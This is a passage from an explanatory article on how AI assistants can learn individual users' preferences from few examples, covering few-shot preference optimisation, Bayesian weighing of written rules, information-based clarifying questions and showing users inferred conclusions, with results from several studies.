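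Singh and colleagues had no large collection of real people's everyday preferences, so they generated more than a million artificial ones. Their first invented users were inconsistent. The same user might prefer vegan cakes in one pair and steakhouses in another, because the description didn't mention diet. When a description left a choice open, the researchers had a language model pick an answer at random and add a matching detail to the description. This made repeated judgements of the same pair much more predictable, reducing their entropy from 0.64, close to the 0.69 of a coin flip, to 0.13.

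The table shows how often each version's answers beat those of the original model, Llama 3.2 3B, in a test with 1,500 invented users. GPT-4o judged the answers using each user's description.

| Version | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Original model with the user's examples in the prompt | 63% |
| Trained on everyone's pooled preferences | 72% |
| FSPO with eight examples | 83% |
| FSPO, writing a description of the user before answering | 90% |
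| Original model, given the user's true description | 91% |

With one, two and four examples, FSPO won 66%, 69% and 72% of comparisons, no better than the model trained on pooled preferences, which has no information about the individual. FSPO did better than that model only with all eight examples, so three favourites would probably not have been enough.

Singh and colleagues also recruited 50 real people, who judged nine pairs of answers and then compared answers to 11 new questions. They preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned to imitate answers from the same data 72% of the time. Neither of those models had learned from pooled preferences, so we can't tell from this study how much of FSPO's advantage came from knowing the individual. The researchers could have measured this by giving some participants answers tailored to someone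 else's examples. Better evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries chose between chatbot answers. FSPO identified the preferred answer 82.8% of the time on PRISM, compared with 61.7% for a model trained on pooled preferences.

The prior is the weak point because it comes mostly from language models' predictions of what people are like, so a user with an unusual combination of tastes may get an answer that suits a more typical person. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which also learns a shared starting point from many users, addresses this by giving extra weight in training to the users whose preferences are hardest to learn.

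### Writing the rules down and weighing them

A model that answers directly from examples has to think of possible rules, weigh them and apply them all at once. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* separates these steps. One language model reads the examples and writes candidate rules in ordinary words. Another turns each rule into a short program, which is run on every number from 1 to 100 to find which numbers the rule covers. A fixed formula then weighs the rules using Bayes' rule.

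The sampling assumption is in the likelihood, where anyone can read it. For the number game, Ellis uses

$$P(x \mid h) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{|h|} + \dfrac{\varepsilon}{100} & \text{if } h \text{ covers } x \\[6pt] \dfrac{\varepsilon}{100} & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

where ε is the chance that an example is just a random number. This is strong sampling with an allowance for stray examples, so one stray number no longer eliminates a rule. For the experiment with the "wudsy" shapes, which appeared whatever the rule was, the likelihood scores only the labels and leaves out |h|, which amounts to weak sampling.

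A designer can switch between the two by changing one line. With the restaurant priors used earlier, the rule "cheap, vegetarian and Thai" has a posterior probability of 0.87 if the likelihood includes |h| and 0.125 if it doesn't. The designer could also add a term for users who have only eaten on one street.

Ellis also fitted the prior to people's judgements by learning which features of a rule's wording make it seem more plausible to them. This mattered most for the shapes, where the fitted system used 100 proposals for each new set and accounted for 81% of the variation in people's answers. It also correctly predicted that people would quickly learn "shapes with the majority colour", a rule that a competing system couldn't express with its 28 built-in logical terms.

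*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to examples that arrive one at a time. After each example, a language model revises the current rules and the formula reweighs them. The paper tests the system on 250 hidden procedures that turn one list of numbers into another. With five proposals per step, the system predicted which procedures people find hard far more accurately than an older program that searched through 500,000.

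The system also reproduces a human weakness, sensitivity to the order of examples. Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any order, but people who see 30, 31 and 33 first tend to settle on "numbers around 30", and stay with it when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow. If 31 comes near the end instead, they settle on multiples of three and disregard 31. Reproducing this effect makes the system a better model of people, but an assistant that did the same would draw different conclusions from the same favourites depending on the order in which the user mentioned them.

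The likelihood that Piriyakulkij and colleagues use for number rules ignores |h|, the count of numbers that fit a rule, so narrower rules get no advantage even though the learner sees only positive examples. Their prior favours short descriptions, and each additional word makes a rule about 2.7 times less probable. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the formula therefore favours "even numbers" over "powers of two" by 2.7 to 1, and more powers of two would never change that. If such a system still selects "powers of two", the language model must never have proposed "even numbers" after seeing the examples. The designer's formula thus sets only part of the sampling assumption, because the language model may also favour some rules over others when it proposes them.

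*HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to conversations. The system keeps five hypotheses about what a user prefers, such as concise technical detail. When the user picks one of several answers, a language model scores how much someone with each preference would like each answer. The softmax rule turns the scores into choice probabilities, and hypotheses that predicted the user's choice gain weight.

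For 50 people from the PRISM dataset, the system predicted 61.4% of choices after 20 turns of conversation, compared with 54.4% for a running summary written by the same language model. When Shen and colleagues withheld four fifths of the choices, the accuracy of a version of the system that used less computation fell from 58.8% to 55.7%, while the running summary's accuracy fell from 54.4% to 45.8%. Keeping several possible explanations of a person's choices seems to help most when feedback is scarce.

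Some of the gain came from skipping about half of the turns, such as greetings or choices where one answer was simply better written. Without this filter, the system's accuracy dropped to 50.5%. It also needs explicit choices between answers, so it can't learn from a user who just types "wrong". Like every method of this kind, it can't consider a rule that nobody proposed.

### Asking

Weighing can't separate two rules that fit every example equally well, but asking one question might. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models find out what they don't know about a user. Each invented user has a few preferences about how an assistant should explain things, such as using little jargon or offering some reassurance. The user answers questions but volunteers nothing. A model has up to five turns with the user before it solves a maths, science or everyday reasoning problem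 for them. For comparison, it also solves the problem both with no information about the user and with the full list of preferences.

Li and colleagues tried 21 models from 2024 and 2025 on ten sets of problems. In 149 of the 210 combinations, asking brought the answers closer to what users wanted. In the other 61, or 29%, the answers suited users less well than generic ones. On a scale where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is an answer based on the full list, the best combination scored 40 and the worst −50. Five models, including o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, improved on every set of problems.

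On average the models asked fewer than 1.5 questions, and those that asked more tended to do better. Li and colleagues attribute many of the failures to asking too little. But when they forced models to ask two, four or eight questions, more questions made the answers worse on maths and science problems, and better only on social ones. Models also solved fewer problems when they had information about users. They solved 65.2% with no information, 61.8% with the full list and 60.1% after asking questions. A learner that used users' replies well wouldn't, on average, do worse for having them, so part of the problem must be how models use the replies.

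There is a standard way to choose a question. For two rules with probabilities p and 1 − p, the assistant's uncertainty in bits is the entropy

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 when the rules are equally probable and 0 when the assistant is certain. The expected information from a question q is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the reply:

$$I(q) = H(p) - \sum_{a} P(a)\,H(p_a)$$

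Here P(a) is the probability of reply a, and p<sub>a</sub> is the probability of the first rule after that reply.

Suppose an assistant thinks a user is equally likely to want vegetarian food or a garden. The table compares three questions, using invented probabilities that allow for some careless replies.

| Question | "Yes" if the user wants a garden | "Yes" if the user wants vegetarian food | Expected information |
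|---|---|---|---|
| Would you like a vegetarian place with a garden? | 90% | 90% | 0 bits |
| Would you like to sit outside? | 90% | 50% | 0.15 bits |
| Would you like a steakhouse with a garden? | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |

The steakhouse question is the best because the two rules predict different replies. Either reply raises one rule's probability to 0.9, which reduces the entropy over the two rules from 1 bit to 0.47 bits.

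Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) apply this calculation to the invented users from PrefDisco in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*. Their system first learns from other users which preferences go together. People who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too, so the system can use one reply to infer preferences it hasn't asked about. After five questions, it achieved between 77% and 87% of the improvement possible with the full list of preferences, depending on the kind of problem. A language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions achieved 55% to 76%, and one that was only told to ask good questions achieved 18% to 31%.

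Most of the benefit in these figures came from a good prior rather than from asking questions. Giving everyone what the average user wants, without asking anything, achieved 72% to 82%. The five questions added only 4 to 6 percentage points, and choosing them by expected information instead of at random saved about one question. The system also works from a fixed list of 15 possible preferences per problem. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had a language model write questions for a shopping assistant and used expected information to pick among them. This found the customer's product more often than prompting alone, though again from a fixed list of products.

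If the sampling assumption is wrong, the estimate of a question's expected information can be wrong too. The user in the last section gave three examples, all from a category of 10 items inside a broader one of 50. A strong-sampling learner gives the narrow category a probability of 0.93, so the expected information from a question that settled which category is right would be 0.36 bits. After five examples, it would be only 0.03 bits. For a learner that allows a 10% chance that the user had only ever met those 10 items, it would still be 1 bit, however many examples the learner had seen. An assistant that wrongly assumes strong sampling can therefore become overconfident and stop asking, even though a single reply could correct it.

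Information is useful only when it can improve the booking. Suppose a booking that suits the user is worth 1 and any other booking is worth 0. If the garden and vegetarian rules are equally probable, a vegetarian canteen without a garden is worth 0.5 on average. After the steakhouse question, the assistant can expect 0.9, so asking is worth 0.4, minus the annoyance to the user. But if a vegetarian restaurant with a garden has a free table, the assistant can book it without asking, and the same 0.53 bits are worth nothing. Similarly, the agent in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) keeps several weighted interpretations of a request and estimates how good an immediate answer would be across all of them.

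A question's wording also matters, because most people will say yes to anything that sounds good. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of how people respond to an assistant's questions, every question offers two options and states a benefit and a drawback of each.

### Showing the user the conclusion

Two films differ in director, length, mood and much else, and a statistical model may attribute a person's choice between them to any of these differences. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People assume that the small classes attracted the student, but nothing in a standard preference model rules out the explanation that Brown comes earlier in the alphabet.

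One method starts with a set of options, such as 100 films. For many pairs of films, a language model lists reasons to choose each one, then condenses the reasons into ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth and humour. It then compares films on each dimension, and a regression connects the results to the 4,096 numbers that represent each film inside the preference model. The preference model then needs only ten weights, instead of 4,096, to represent a user's taste.

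After each choice, the assistant shows what it would conclude about the three dimensions on which the two options differ most, for instance that the user loves emotional films. The user can correct these conclusions. The final weights w minimize

$$-\sum_{t} \log P(\text{choice}_t \mid w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w-\bar{w}\rVert^2$$

The first term measures how badly the weights predict the choices. The second keeps the weights small, and the third pulls them towards w̄, the weights that the user's corrections imply. The last two terms act as a prior, and μ sets how much the corrections count.

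Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films, each making 20 choices. A third of the participants only made choices, another third also kept or removed each conclusion, and the rest could move each conclusion along a five-step scale that, for films, ran from "skip" to "love". The researchers measured how often the fitted weights predicted a choice left out of the fitting. The last two rows of the table show what the corrections added to a model that already used the named dimensions.

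| Change | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Keeping or removing conclusions | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Moving conclusions along the scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

Random dimensions are a weak baseline for judging named ones. Ten unnamed dimensions chosen to capture as much of the variation between options as possible did about as well as the named ones on films and somewhat worse on dilemmas. The names matter more because they give users something to correct. Corrections helped most when users had made only a few choices, and helped less as they made more.

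Participants who made corrections also preferred the summary of their tastes that took the corrections into account. This was true even of those who kept or removed conclusions about films, although their corrections hadn't improved the predictions. A user's approval is therefore weak evidence that a summary is accurate. People may approve of a flattering description, or may not know why they picked a film. On the dilemmas, predictions were best when the corrections counted for less than they had during the experiment, which also suggests some caution in trusting them.

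### Which mistakes each approach can correct

| Approach | Mistake it can correct | Mistake it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Training on many users | A prior that doesn't match what people usually want | Misreading a user unlike those in training |
| Weighing written rules | A wrong sampling assumption, or careless updating | Overlooking a rule that nobody proposed |
| Asking | Guessing between rules that fit the examples equally well | False confidence, which makes asking seem pointless |
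| Showing the conclusion | A wrong conclusion the assistant is sure of | Users' mistakes about their own reasons |

The patient in the earlier example always chose family doctors who explained things well, which could mean the patient wanted a family doctor or wanted good explanations. If most patients care about good explanations, training on many users would make that the likelier reason, but the assistant would then misjudge a patient who wants a family doctor. Written rules would keep both reasons as possibilities without deciding between them. Asking whether the patient would choose a specialist who explains things well would settle it, but the assistant would ask only if it was unsure enough. If it had already concluded that the patient wants family doctors, showing the patient that conclusion would be the best chance of correcting it.

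The same is true of the newcomer who has eaten on only one street. A designer can account for limited experience in the likelihood, but only if they think of it beforehand. Someone who reads "only likes vegetarian Thai food" can object without knowing anything about sampling, even if nobody foresaw the reason.

Questions and corrections take the user's time, however, while the other two approaches take little or no extra time. The participants who checked three conclusions after every choice were paid. The Google developers who hardly ever rated their coding assistant's answers would probably not check three conclusions each time. A short summary that a user sees occasionally might get more attention. FSPO's descriptions of users and HyperTrace's five hypotheses are already in ordinary words, so a developer could show them to users without first building anything like the ten dimensions.
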